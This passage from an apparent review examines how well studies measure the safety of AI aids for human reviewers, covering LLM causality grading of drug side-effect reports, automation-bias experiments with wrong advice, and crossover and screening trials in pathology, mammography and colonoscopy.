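Ha and colleagues used the best reference standard for causality but the most unusual cases. They accepted only reports with a start and end date for every drug, information that was almost always missing from the reports given to GPT-5.2. To find cases for the "certain" category, they searched 6,228 reports in which the reaction had returned when the patient took the drug again, but only 30 met the inclusion criteria. They also sampled equally from reports with two to eleven suspected drugs, so complicated cases were more common in their sample than in the database.

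In the three studies that used GPT-5.2, MARCA and the newer Gemini and GPT models, the researchers turned database fields into a standard description of each case. Someone had already read the original letter or email, picked out the facts and coded them, so the studies don't test whether a model would notice the hospital stay near the end of the Porto email. MARCA's models received at most 1,400 characters of case information, so they might not have received such a detail in a long case.

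In the biomedical-model study, the two experts gave the same answer to every question on all 150 reports, with both algorithms. This is odd, because experienced raters in other studies have often disagreed. The paper presents the perfect agreement as a strength because it sets a clear ceiling for the models. But the experts may have shared a set of narrow rules, or the reports may have contained so little information that "unknown" was usually the only possible answer. In either case, the ceiling would be lower with other experts or fuller reports.

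All the named models are now old. Even the newest, GPT-5.4, from March 2026, predates the models that found nearly all the planted errors in clinical trial manuscripts. Current models would probably make far fewer of the procedural errors that Abate and colleagues found. It is less clear whether they would agree better with experts on what counts as "possible", since experts disagree with each other about that. In Ha and colleagues' study, the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, last updated in June 2025, beat GPT-5.4 by almost 12 percentage points.

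*Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the same design, comparing models with experts at identifying the main suspect drug in a report. Several members of Ha's team also worked on this study.

### From expert-level agreement to a safe aid

A tool that agrees with experts about as well as they agree with each other is not necessarily safe to use as an aid, though Heckmann and colleagues come close to arguing that it is in the GPT-5.2 paper. They cite a 2007 study by Arimone and colleagues in which five senior experts reached a κ of only 0.05 when assessing 31 drug–event pairs. They argue that if experts struggle to agree, a model can't realistically be expected to match one panel perfectly, and that the practical question is whether it works well enough as a first pass that handles the clear cases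 automatically.

Nobody should expect a tool to match experts perfectly. But if a tool only has to agree with experts as well as they agree with each other, the standard gets easier to meet when experts disagree more, even if the tool hasn't improved. Arimone's experts had a κ of 0.12 on the search for causes other than the drug. GPT-5.2's κ on the corresponding Naranjo question was 0.18, so it would meet the standard on that question, although its total scores in the same study had almost no relation to the experts' totals. Low agreement among experts is a reason to distrust the reference standard, and it makes good and bad tools hard to tell apart.

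The experts in Ha and colleagues' study agreed well with each other, and the best model agreed with them less often. Their κ of 0.762 implies that any two experts gave the same grade to about 87% of the pairs. The model matched their majority verdict on 80%, even though a majority verdict should be easier to match than one person's grade.

A tool that agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other could still hide a safety signal if its errors all involve the same drug. For example, two experts might disagree on 20 reports in 100, with one stricter about some drugs and the other about others, which would not hide a signal. A tool might also disagree with them on 20 in 100, but always because it clears the same new blood-pressure tablet.

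MARCA's disagreements with experts were mostly in one direction. On the question about other causes, where a low score means that something other than the drug could explain the event, MARCA scored 205 pairs lower than the experts did and 23 higher. It also moved 195 pairs from "possible" down to "doubtful" and 100 the other way. Lopez and colleagues caution that these differences don't show which side was right. But if a department's reviewers all started from MARCA's output, they would all be influenced towards clearing the drug.

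Even a tool whose errors are well scattered might not be a safe aid, because safety depends on what the reviewer does with its output. A study that tests the tool alone estimates the tool's error rate (t) but not d or i, so it can't give the residual error rate. If the experts' majority is taken as correct, the best model in Ha and colleagues' study has a t of 19.6%. The table shows two reviewers who might use it.

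| | Errors caught (d) | Correct grades spoiled (i) | Residual error rate (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer who reads each report closely | 80% | 2% | 5.5% |
| Reviewer who mostly accepts the tool's grade | 30% | 1% | 14.5% |

If both reviewers were wrong in 10% of cases without the tool, using the tool would nearly halve the first reviewer's error rate and raise the second's by almost half. Ha and colleagues' results fit both outcomes equally well. They also lack a baseline, because nobody measured how often the experts, or an ordinary case reviewer, would have been wrong under the same conditions.

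The tool's reasoning scored better, but that doesn't show that it helps reviewers. A rationale that cites the right facts lets reviewers check a grade quickly, but a fluent one may also persuade them to accept a wrong grade. Heckmann and colleagues argue in the biomedical-model paper that a score without documented reasons is of little use to the person who makes the final decision. That requirement is sensible, but their study didn't include anyone in that role, so it can't show whether good reasons would improve decisions.

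MARCA came closest to assisted review because a person turned the agents' rationales into scores. But Lopez and colleagues compared only her final scores with the reference. They have no scores from a reviewer who worked without the agents, and no count of the misleading rationales she noticed and overruled.

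## Experiments on reviewers who receive wrong AI advice

In a wrong-advice experiment, reviewers judge a series of cases, a known share of which come with wrong advice. In the most informative version, they judge every case both with and without the advice. The experimenter then counts how many correct judgements turned wrong and how many wrong ones turned right.

With the email from Porto, a reviewer who changes "serious" to "non-serious" after seeing the tool's summary makes the error because of the summary. A reviewer who had already overlooked the hospital stay is also wrong, but the summary didn't cause the error. The experiments below used doctors, online workers and army cadets. None used reports of side effects, so their percentages don't apply directly to pharmacovigilance.

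### Radiologists and false suggestions

Dratsch and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2023, with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a scale that runs from benign to malignant, with the help of a rating they believed came from a new AI product. The product didn't exist. The first ten suggested ratings were all correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that each group of radiologists rated correctly.

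| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. Both columns come from readings with a suggestion, so the gap between them doesn't measure the harm compared with having no tool. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% correctly on their own, for example, correct suggestions raised their score by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40.

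In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. On ten of the scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. The three inexperienced readers rated these ten scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the markings, but in only 7 with them. The count fell from 18 to 14 for the moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for the very experienced ones.

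Experience protected reviewers from wrong AI advice completely in the aneurysm study and partially in the other. But the aneurysm result comes from only three very experienced readers. Even if their 30 readings were independent, the 95% interval around "no change" would extend about 24 percentage points either way, so a sizeable effect is still possible.

Some studies use a simpler rule to count automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainees in breast imaging, counted it whenever a trainee's answer matched the tool's wrong suggestion. This count includes trainees who would have made the same mistake unaided, so it overstates the tool's influence on hard cases.

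### Pathologists and a model's own mistakes

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used errors that a working model actually made. Their 28 participants, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. They judged 20 images alone, then again at least two weeks later with the model's estimates. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

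An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for direct DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assisted judgements, the expert switched to the model's side of that threshold. The switch corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. Rosbach and colleagues therefore report an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560).

By this measure the model did slightly more harm than good, although a difference of 38 to 29 could easily be chance. Yet the average error in the estimates fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. The two results are compatible because, if the true figure is 24%, an expert who moves from 10% to 26% becomes much more accurate but also crosses to the wrong side of the threshold.

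Some of the 67 changes probably had nothing to do with the model. Experts who estimate the same image twice rarely give the same number, and an estimate near 25% can cross that cutoff through this variation alone. The study had no group that repeated the task without the model, which would have shown how often this happens.

Experts abandoned a correct judgement 19 times in 280 with the countdown and 19 times in 280 without it. Those errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 28 percentage points instead of 19, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But the difference is weak evidence for that conclusion, because each group had only 19 errors and their sizes varied widely.

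The full set of judgements gives a firmer result. On average, experts moved 48% of the way from their own estimate to the model's without the countdown, and 54% with it. An expert who would have said 20% unaided and sees the model's estimate of 40% would therefore end up near 30%, on the other side of the threshold. Experts who were more experienced or had felt surer of their unaided estimates moved less. Those who felt surer of their assisted estimates moved more, so a reviewer's confidence after seeing the tool's answer is weak evidence that she has checked it.

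### When a correction takes more work

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether people correct a tool less when correcting takes effort. They asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports, though the researchers had written the suggestions. After three opening tables, every participant checked seven more, including four with wrong suggestions. Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right one.

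As predicted, the people who had to type objected less often and accepted more wrong suggestions. They also rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group, and a regression that adjusted for differences between participants showed no effect on accuracy. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to object whether or not they had reason to, although Beck and colleagues emphasise the missed errors.

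Both the error detection rate (d) and the share of correct outputs that reviewers spoil (i) fell. Which matters more depends on how often the tool is wrong. In this test, four-sevenths of the suggestions were wrong. If a tool were wrong in only 5% of its outputs, nearly all the outputs would be correct ones that reviewers could spoil, so the same reluctance to change the tool's outputs would lower the overall error rate. A safety department might still not want that reluctance, because more of the tool's own errors would remain, and those can lean in one direction.

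Success also depended heavily on the type of error. Participants caught 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table. They caught only 31% of errors that broke one of the reporting rules, even though the rules were on the screen. Recognising a breach requires understanding the rule, while anyone can compare a number with a table. Similarly, a reviewer checking a tool's case summary can spot a wrong date more easily than a wrong causality grade.

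Neither the accuracy of the three opening suggestions, which were either all right or all wrong, nor a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants changed people's vigilance. Among the participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, sceptics caught more errors than those who viewed AI favourably, but they also raised more false objections. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that making reviewers more sceptical would make them more accurate.

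### What the rate is a share of

Published rates of automation bias range from a few per cent to well over half, partly because researchers use different denominators. They usually count the correct judgements that wrong advice overturned, then divide by all cases, by the cases with wrong advice, or by only those cases with wrong advice in which the person's first answer was right. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, use the last denominator and call the result the commission-error rate.

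*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw a language model's answer with passages from medical sources and could change their own. The model was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. In 48 of those 92, the physician had first answered correctly, and in 17 of the 48, the physician then gave up the correct answer.

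*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries, who had done the same task three years earlier.

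| Correct answers lost to wrong AI advice, as a share of | Physicians | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases with AI advice | 2.3% | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Cases with wrong advice | 18% | 8% | 18% |
| Cases with wrong advice and a right first answer | 35% | about 11% | about 35% |

The physicians do no better than the public in the last row, which is the fairest comparison of the three. They look the most resistant in the first row, but that row favors them because their tool was wrong in only one case in eight, while the AI in the aircraft task was wrong about half the time. The last row's figures for cadets and the public are estimates. They assume that people's first answers were as accurate as their answers in the practice rounds, 77% for cadets and 52% for the public.

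The pathologists' 7% has the same problem, because it is a share of all cases. If the model had been on the wrong side of the threshold for five of the 20 images, and the experts' first answers had been right 80% of the time, the 38 correct answers that were changed to wrong ones would be about a third of the correct answers that met wrong advice. Rates of this kind depend on how often each study's advice was wrong, so similar rates are weak evidence that reviewers behave alike. This weakens the reassurance that Rosbach and colleagues take from an earlier review, which found rates of 6% to 11% in other medical fields.

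When people can ignore the tool, the rate at which they abandon correct answers should also be calculated only from the cases where they consulted it. Roy and colleagues ran their experiment on AI agents, which could choose whether to consult a tool that gave false findings. One agent seemed to abandon only 20% of its correct answers, but in nearly half of the cases it had never asked for the finding. When it had asked, it abandoned 37.5%. A department whose reviewers choose whether to open the AI summary would need the same correction. Otherwise, it would count unopened summaries as cases where reviewers resisted wrong advice.

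The comparison between cadets and the public also needs care because, with two possible answers, a score of 52% in the practice rounds is hardly better than chance. People who have guessed have little reason to prefer their guess to the advice, and giving up a lucky guess for wrong advice isn't the same as abandoning a well-founded judgement. Kahn and colleagues found that cadets were less prone to follow wrong advice even after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. They suggest that military and AI training may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

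Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and they treat this as a sign of distrust. But the figure seems to count people who were already right and saw no reason to switch. The total for each group is about the number of easier trials with an AI adviser, including those in which the advice matched the person's first answer. The 45% therefore can't show whether cadets or the public undervalue correct advice.

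### Why people follow wrong advice

Following a tool is often reasonable. The physicians scored 71% on their own and 83% with the language model, while the model alone was right in 87.5% of the same decisions. A physician who copied every answer from the model would have scored higher than the average physician who judged each one. Any policy of giving weight to a better adviser will sometimes lead reviewers to abandon correct answers of their own. "Bias" is a fairer term when the reviewer had the means to see that a particular answer was wrong and did not use them, as when the email on her desk mentions the hospital.

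People don't use those means partly because checking takes effort. Beck and colleagues draw on a framework from survey research, where clerks have long checked each other's codes. According to this framework, people limit their mental effort, judge by rules of thumb, trust sources they like or consider competent, and expect a system's output to follow some logic. Some answers also take more work to check than others. A reviewer can confirm a date in seconds, but checking that a ten-page hospital letter mentions no other suspect medicine means reading all ten pages.

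The word "automation" may be too narrow for what these experiments measure. Cadets and members of the public switched their answers almost as often for a human analyst as for an AI. Roy and colleagues describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice lowered clinicians' accuracy about as much when it was labeled as coming from a human expert as when it was labeled as coming from an AI. The cadets reacted more to the adviser's record, switching nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested. A department that tells reviewers how well its tool has been validated may therefore make them more willing to accept the tool's mistakes.

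Evidence displayed beside the answer can have the same effect. In the dermatology study, physicians rated whether each cited passage supported the model's answer before making their final choice. When the model was wrong, they kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases where they saw no support for the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought at least one passage supported it. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can concern the right disease or drug without establishing the claim.

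These are small numbers, and the researchers didn't control which answers seemed to have support. A plausible wrong answer could have both persuaded the physicians and made the passage look relevant. If so, removing the citations would not have prevented many errors. Still, source links are a common remedy for unreliable summaries, and here they did not reliably expose the errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove that effect either.

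Training in AI doesn't remove automation bias. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomised trial on automation bias among physicians trained in AI literacy, and Chanda and colleagues report a study in which flawed suggestions from a language model lowered accuracy despite such training.

The order of judgement probably also matters. The mammogram readers saw the AI's suggestion from the start, while the dermatologists and cadets first gave their own answer. Answering first gives people reasons to defend and makes a change of mind visible. The dermatologists still gave up a third of the correct answers that the model contradicted. The tasks differ too much to show how many more they would have got wrong if they had seen the model's answer first.

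### Experts on their own tasks

The strongest evidence against a large effect comes from comparing the studies' participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine had recruited online workers for tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of. In all four without, the participants were experts working on tasks from their own field. When experts working in their own field did show the bias, the evidence for it was much weaker.

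The survey suggests that much of the reported bias may come from participants who had no incentive to check the advice properly. That would be good news for safety departments, whose reviewers know the task and are accountable for the result. This explanation also fits the aneurysm study and the smaller shifts among experienced pathologists. But expert studies tend to be small because experts are scarce, and a small study can easily miss a moderate effect. The four that detected no effect are therefore weaker evidence than they appear.

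The mammogram experiment is also hard to reconcile with the survey's explanation. Its very experienced radiologists were doing a familiar task, and they still got most of the wrongly labelled mammograms wrong. They knew that no patient depended on their answers, which may have made them less careful than at work. But people who know that researchers are watching may also take more care than usual, so the artificial setting didn't clearly bias the results in either direction.

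Expertise may not protect against errors of omission at all. Roy and colleagues cite an analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues of older mammography software that marks suspicious areas. The software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points for the least discerning readers and lowered it by 14.5 points for the six most discerning. One explanation is that skilled readers used to find cancers the software missed, but searched less once they had its marks. Kahn and colleagues note that their aircraft task could test only errors of commission, because every error began with a recommendation. Most of these experiments have the same limitation, so the risk from incomplete summaries remains largely unmeasured.

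### Whether too much wrong advice distorts the results

The advice in these experiments was wrong more often than a department would accept from a tool it was buying. It was wrong 30% of the time in the main part of the mammogram study, about half the time in the aircraft task and 57% of the time in the emissions task. By contrast, staff at the company described in the CIOMS guidance corrected about 3.5% of the data points that GPT-4 had filled in.

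Experiments with a high share of wrong advice exaggerate the total number of errors. The very experienced radiologists gave a wrong rating for 54.5% of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion. Because 30% of the suggestions were wrong, they made about 16 such errors per 100 mammograms. If only 3% had been wrong and the radiologists had behaved the same way, they would have made about 1.6.

A review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Reviewers in daily use, where AI errors are rare, may therefore catch a smaller share of them than reviewers in an experiment. The emissions study found no such effect when its opening suggestions were all right or all wrong, but it varied only three suggestions, and participants had to work out for themselves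 which ones were wrong.

If radiologists rated only 25% of the mammograms with wrong suggestions correctly, rather than 45.5%, because AI errors were rare, the number of errors per 100 mammograms would rise from 1.6 to about 2.3, still far below 16. But a patient whose mammogram came with a wrong suggestion would be almost half as likely to get a correct rating. The experiments thus overstate how often wrong advice will lead to errors, and they probably understate how likely a reviewer is to make an error when the advice is wrong.

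The mix of cases can also affect how readers respond. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, gave breast radiologists cases from equal numbers of women with and without cancer to test how a high share of cancers would affect them, with and without a commercial AI system. Radiologists who have just seen cancer in half the women may be slower to believe a tool that labels the next one healthy. Similarly, a test set in which half the reports are serious could make safety reviewers unusually wary of the label "non-serious".

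The share of wrong advice also determines whether a tool appears to help. The dermatologists gave up 35% of their correct answers when the model was wrong, and adopted the model's answer in 64% of cases when they were wrong and it was right. If p is their accuracy without the model and t is the model's error rate, and if their errors are unrelated to the model's, then

correct answers lost = 0.35 × p × t

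correct answers gained = 0.64 × (1 − p) × (1 − t)

With p at 71%, the physicians' gains and losses from using the model are equal when it is wrong about 43% of the time. In the study it was wrong 12.5% of the time, and the physicians gained far more than they lost. An experimenter who planted wrong answers in half the questions could have found that the same physicians, behaving the same way, did better without the model.

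The break-even point is much lower for reviewers who rarely make mistakes. If p is 95%, the tool has few mistakes to correct and many correct answers it could change to wrong ones, so it makes reviewers worse if it is wrong more than about 9% of the time. The same tool could therefore help a department's reviewers grade causality, where they often make mistakes, but make them worse at judging seriousness, where they rarely do.

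## Trials that compare assisted with unassisted review

A trial that compares assisted with unassisted review keeps the tool's real error rate, so it measures the tool's net effect on reviewers' decisions. In a study that plants wrong advice, the experimenter decides how often the tool fails.

### Crossover and parallel-group trials

In a crossover trial, every reviewer judges every case twice, once with the tool and once without. Differences in reviewers' skill and in the difficulty of the cases affect both conditions equally, so a few reviewers can give a fairly precise answer. However, the first reading can affect the second. A reviewer who had the tool first may remember some of its answers, which raises her unaided score and makes the tool look less useful. One who worked alone first gets a second look at the case along with the tool, which makes the tool look more useful. Researchers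 therefore randomise the order and leave a washout period between the rounds, long enough for reviewers to forget the cases.

In a parallel-group trial, each case or reviewer belongs to only one group. This avoids the problem of reviewers remembering cases, but one group may get harder cases by chance, so the trial needs many more cases. The design therefore suits a screening programme with 100,000 women better than a department with eight reviewers.

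Both designs need a reference standard from outside the review. Scoring both rounds against decisions that reviewers made with the tool would favour the assisted round, a problem known as incorporation bias. A safer standard uses information that the reviewers didn't have in either round, such as a laboratory test result or what later happened to the patient.

### Eight pathologists and 658 cases

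*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a crossover trial of PulmoFoundation, a program that reads microscope slides of lung tissue. Eight pathologists from one Chinese hospital, four senior and four junior, judged 658 cases with and without the program's diagnosis on the screen, with a four-week washout period in between. Depending on the case, they had to tell benign from malignant tissue, distinguish two types of lung cancer, decide whether a tumour had started in the lung, or name the organ it came from.

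The pathologists saw only slides with a standard stain. For difficult cases, the reference diagnosis also drew on antibody stains, better-preserved tissue sections and other clinical information.

Accuracy was 83.2% without the program and 91.7% with it. All eight pathologists improved, by between 2.3 and 14.7 percentage points. Junior pathologists gained an average of 12.5 points, and senior pathologists gained 4.4.

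The individual pathologists' scores can be used to check whether remembering cases from the first round affected the second. In the first round, when every case was new, the four pathologists with the program averaged 91.8% and the four without it 82.3%. After the switch, the first four averaged 84.2% without the program and the others 91.5% with it. The gap therefore shrank from 9.6 points to 7.3. Pathologists may have remembered some of the program's answers, but with only four people in each group, differences in skill could also explain the change. Either way, the benefit doesn't depend on the repeated readings, because it was already there in the first round.

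Six of the eight pathologists also co-wrote the paper, and at least one helped to design the trial and analyse the data. This seems inconsistent with the paper's statement that the readers didn't know the study's hypotheses. People who hope a program will do well may try harder when they are using it.

### What counts as harm

Each pathologist's two readings of a case form a pair. The published counts make it possible to sort all 5,264 pairs by whether the program was right.

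| Pathologist's diagnosis | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 4,327 | 22 |
| Wrong alone, right with the program | 473 | 4 |
| Right alone, wrong with the program | 20 | 12 |
| Wrong both times | 324 | 82 |
| Total | 5,144 | 120 |

In 32 pairs (0.6%), the pathologist was right without the program but wrong with it. The program was right in 20 of these, so wrong advice can't explain those errors. Most of the 20 were probably cases that the same person would judge differently on different days. Guo and colleagues' strict definition of harm excludes them because it counts only pairs in which the pathologist was right without the program and then adopted its wrong answer. The other 12 pairs (0.2%) met that definition.

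The figure is so small mainly because the program was rarely wrong. Eight pathologists each read the 15 cases it got wrong, which gives the 120 pairs of pathologist and case in the last column. In 34 of those pairs, the pathologist had been right when working alone, and in 12 of the 34 (35%), the pathologist gave up the correct answer. The share was the same among the dermatology physicians who saw a language model's wrong answers.

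The program also tended to be wrong on the same cases as the pathologists. On those 15 cases, pathologists working without it were right only 28% of the time. Program and pathologist were both wrong in 86 pairs, about four times the 20 expected if their errors were unrelated. This left few correct diagnoses for the program to overturn. If the program had failed on cases of ordinary difficulty, and pathologists had deferred to it at the same rate, the strict count would have been about 35 instead of 12.

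Pathologists gave the program's wrong answer in 93 of the 120 pairs. The strict definition leaves out 81 of these because the pathologist was also wrong when reading alone. Leaving them out is reasonable if she would have made the same mistake anyway, but a wrong label can also confirm a mistake she might have corrected on a second look. Pathologists corrected 59% of their errors when the program was right and 5% when it was wrong. Nobody read the cases twice without the program, so the trial can't show how many errors a second look alone would have corrected.

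All 15 of the program's errors were among the 242 cases, about a third of the total, in which it was least confident. The researchers didn't show its confidence to the pathologists, so they had no warning about which cases deserved extra care. Guo and colleagues propose testing whether showing it would help.

In most of the errors that remained, the program was right and the pathologist was wrong. This happened in 344 of the 438 readings that pathologists got wrong while using the program. The program alone was 97.7% accurate, so a pathologist who copied every answer would have been more accurate than the average pathologist who used her judgment. This is not a good argument for removing the pathologist, because the program was trained on slides from the same hospital. In a separate test, the program distinguished lung cancers from tumours that had spread from elsewhere, using tissue removed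 in surgery. It scored 0.989 at that hospital but 0.902 and 0.869 at two others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Agreement among the eight pathologists, measured by Fleiss' κ, rose from 0.55 to 0.76. Most of the new agreement was on correct diagnoses, since wrong readings fell from 883 to 438. But wrong readings rose from 86 to 94 on the 15 cases that the program got wrong.

### A tool in live screening

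The German PRAIM study followed a commercial tool in routine use at 12 breast-screening sites. In Germany, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays separately. If either radiologist finds something suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The tool tagged the least suspicious examinations "normal" in the work list. It also showed an alert, called the safety net, when a radiologist judged an examination clear but the tool rated it highly suspicious.

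*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed 461,818 women. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used an AI tool. Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the tool and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with the tool and 38.3 without it. The research team included staff of Vara, the company that makes the tool.

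These results depend heavily on a statistical adjustment, because the women were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the tool's viewer, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the tagged examinations in the new viewer and the rest in their usual software, partly because the new viewer at first lacked a zoom function. As a result, the tool's group had more examinations that looked healthy.

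| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations tagged "normal" | 59.4% | 53.3% |
| Cancers per 1,000 women, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers per 1,000 untagged examinations, unadjusted | 15.7 | 12.5 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |

The unadjusted gain in detection is 8% for all women and 25% for those without the tag. To correct for the imbalance, Eisemann and colleagues estimated how likely each examination was to be in the tool's group, given its tag and the radiologists who read it. They then gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group.

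The researchers also ran the analysis on an imaginary tool that did nothing. The estimated effect was 0.8%, close to the correct answer of zero, which they took as evidence that no bias remained. But the interval ran from −9.9% to +11.6%, and a bias at the upper end would account for about two-thirds of the reported gain.

Radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The paper states that these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, although the second radiologist might have caught some. Nobody yet knows how many of the women whose alerts radiologists rejected had cancer.

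The "normal" tag could make radiologists less careful. Radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations in the tool's group, but would have found 36 at the other group's rate. However, they sent tagged examinations to the consensus conference about equally often in both groups (5.2% and 5.1%), which doesn't suggest less careful reading. The tool's group may also have had fewer cancers because radiologists moved some worrying examinations to their usual viewer. PRAIM can't yet show whether the tag caused radiologists to miss cancers, because it counts a woman as healthy if nobody found her cancer.

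### Why later cancers are a better test

Detecting more cancers isn't always better, either. In PRAIM, about 60% of the extra cancers detected (one per 1,000 women) were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early growth confined to the milk ducts. Some of these growths would never become dangerous.

Interval cancers help with both problems. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues, 2026) defines them as breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. If a woman finds a lump 14 months after an all-clear, she goes to her doctor regardless of the tool's score for her X-ray, and a laboratory confirms the cancer from a tissue sample. Because this diagnosis doesn't depend on the tool's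 output, it can reveal cancers that the tool missed. Interval cancers also include those that both the radiologist and the tool overlooked, which comparing the two would not reveal.

Some interval cancers weren't visible at screening, so not all of them are reading errors. In a randomised trial, though, the cancers that weren't visible should be about equally common in both groups.

Gommers and colleagues report the interval cancers in MASAI, a Swedish parallel-group trial. According to HealthDay (2026), the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Lund University explains that in the AI group, a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the AI marked suspicious areas. In the group without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram.

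ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that earlier analyses found 44% less screen reading and 29% more cancers detected with AI. The final analysis found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it.

The medical news site ecancer presents this as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. But the rates correspond to about 82 women in one group and 93 in the other, and chance could easily produce such a difference. The trial was designed to test whether screening with AI was worse by more than a set margin, and it wasn't. Many women in the AI group had only one radiologist instead of two, so this result counts against the view that removing an independent human reading must lead to more missed cancers. The trial doesn't show how the marks affected radiologists' vigilance, because the AI group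 differed in both the marks and the number of readers.

Sensitivity was 73.8% without AI and significantly higher with it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. The published figures imply that sensitivity was about 80% with AI, and that screening found roughly 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. With AI, about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women were found at screening and 0.2 fewer afterwards, or one fewer interval cancer for every seven extra detections. Some of the other six would presumably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. All seven raise measured sensitivity, so a tool that finds many harmless growths can look better than it is.

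Measured sensitivity also depends on how long researchers follow patients after screening. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's mammography tool on 115,973 mammograms from British screening services, with 39 months of follow-up. Over that period, the first radiologist had found 43.7% of the cancers and the tool alone would have found 54.1%. Longer follow-up reveals more missed cancers, but it also adds cancers that nobody could have seen on the original image.

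### Unaided skill after regular use

All these comparisons treat unaided review as a fixed baseline, but regular use of a tool might change how people work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined this at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find polyps. They looked at colonoscopies done without AI and compared the share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, before and after the centres introduced AI.

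The Hospitalist reports that this share fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall, which remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

The two periods involved different patients, and nobody knows how many of them had an adenoma, so a healthier group of patients would produce the same result as less careful doctors. The mix of patients matters a lot, since the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in those aged 60 or over. Statistical adjustment can't correct for differences between the groups that nobody recorded.

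The examinations done with AI add to the doubt. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these, less than their unaided rate before AI arrived. Yet numerous trials have shown that AI raises detection, according to the science news service Scimex. Either the doctors' own performance had fallen so far that the tool couldn't make up for it, or something else had lowered detection with and without AI. Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that the centres randomly assigned the later colonoscopies to AI or no AI. This makes it fair to compare the later rates of 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it, but it doesn't make the earlier and later periods comparable.

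Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their observational study. A stronger design would introduce the tool at different centres on randomly chosen dates, so that centres still waiting for it could serve as a comparison over the same months.

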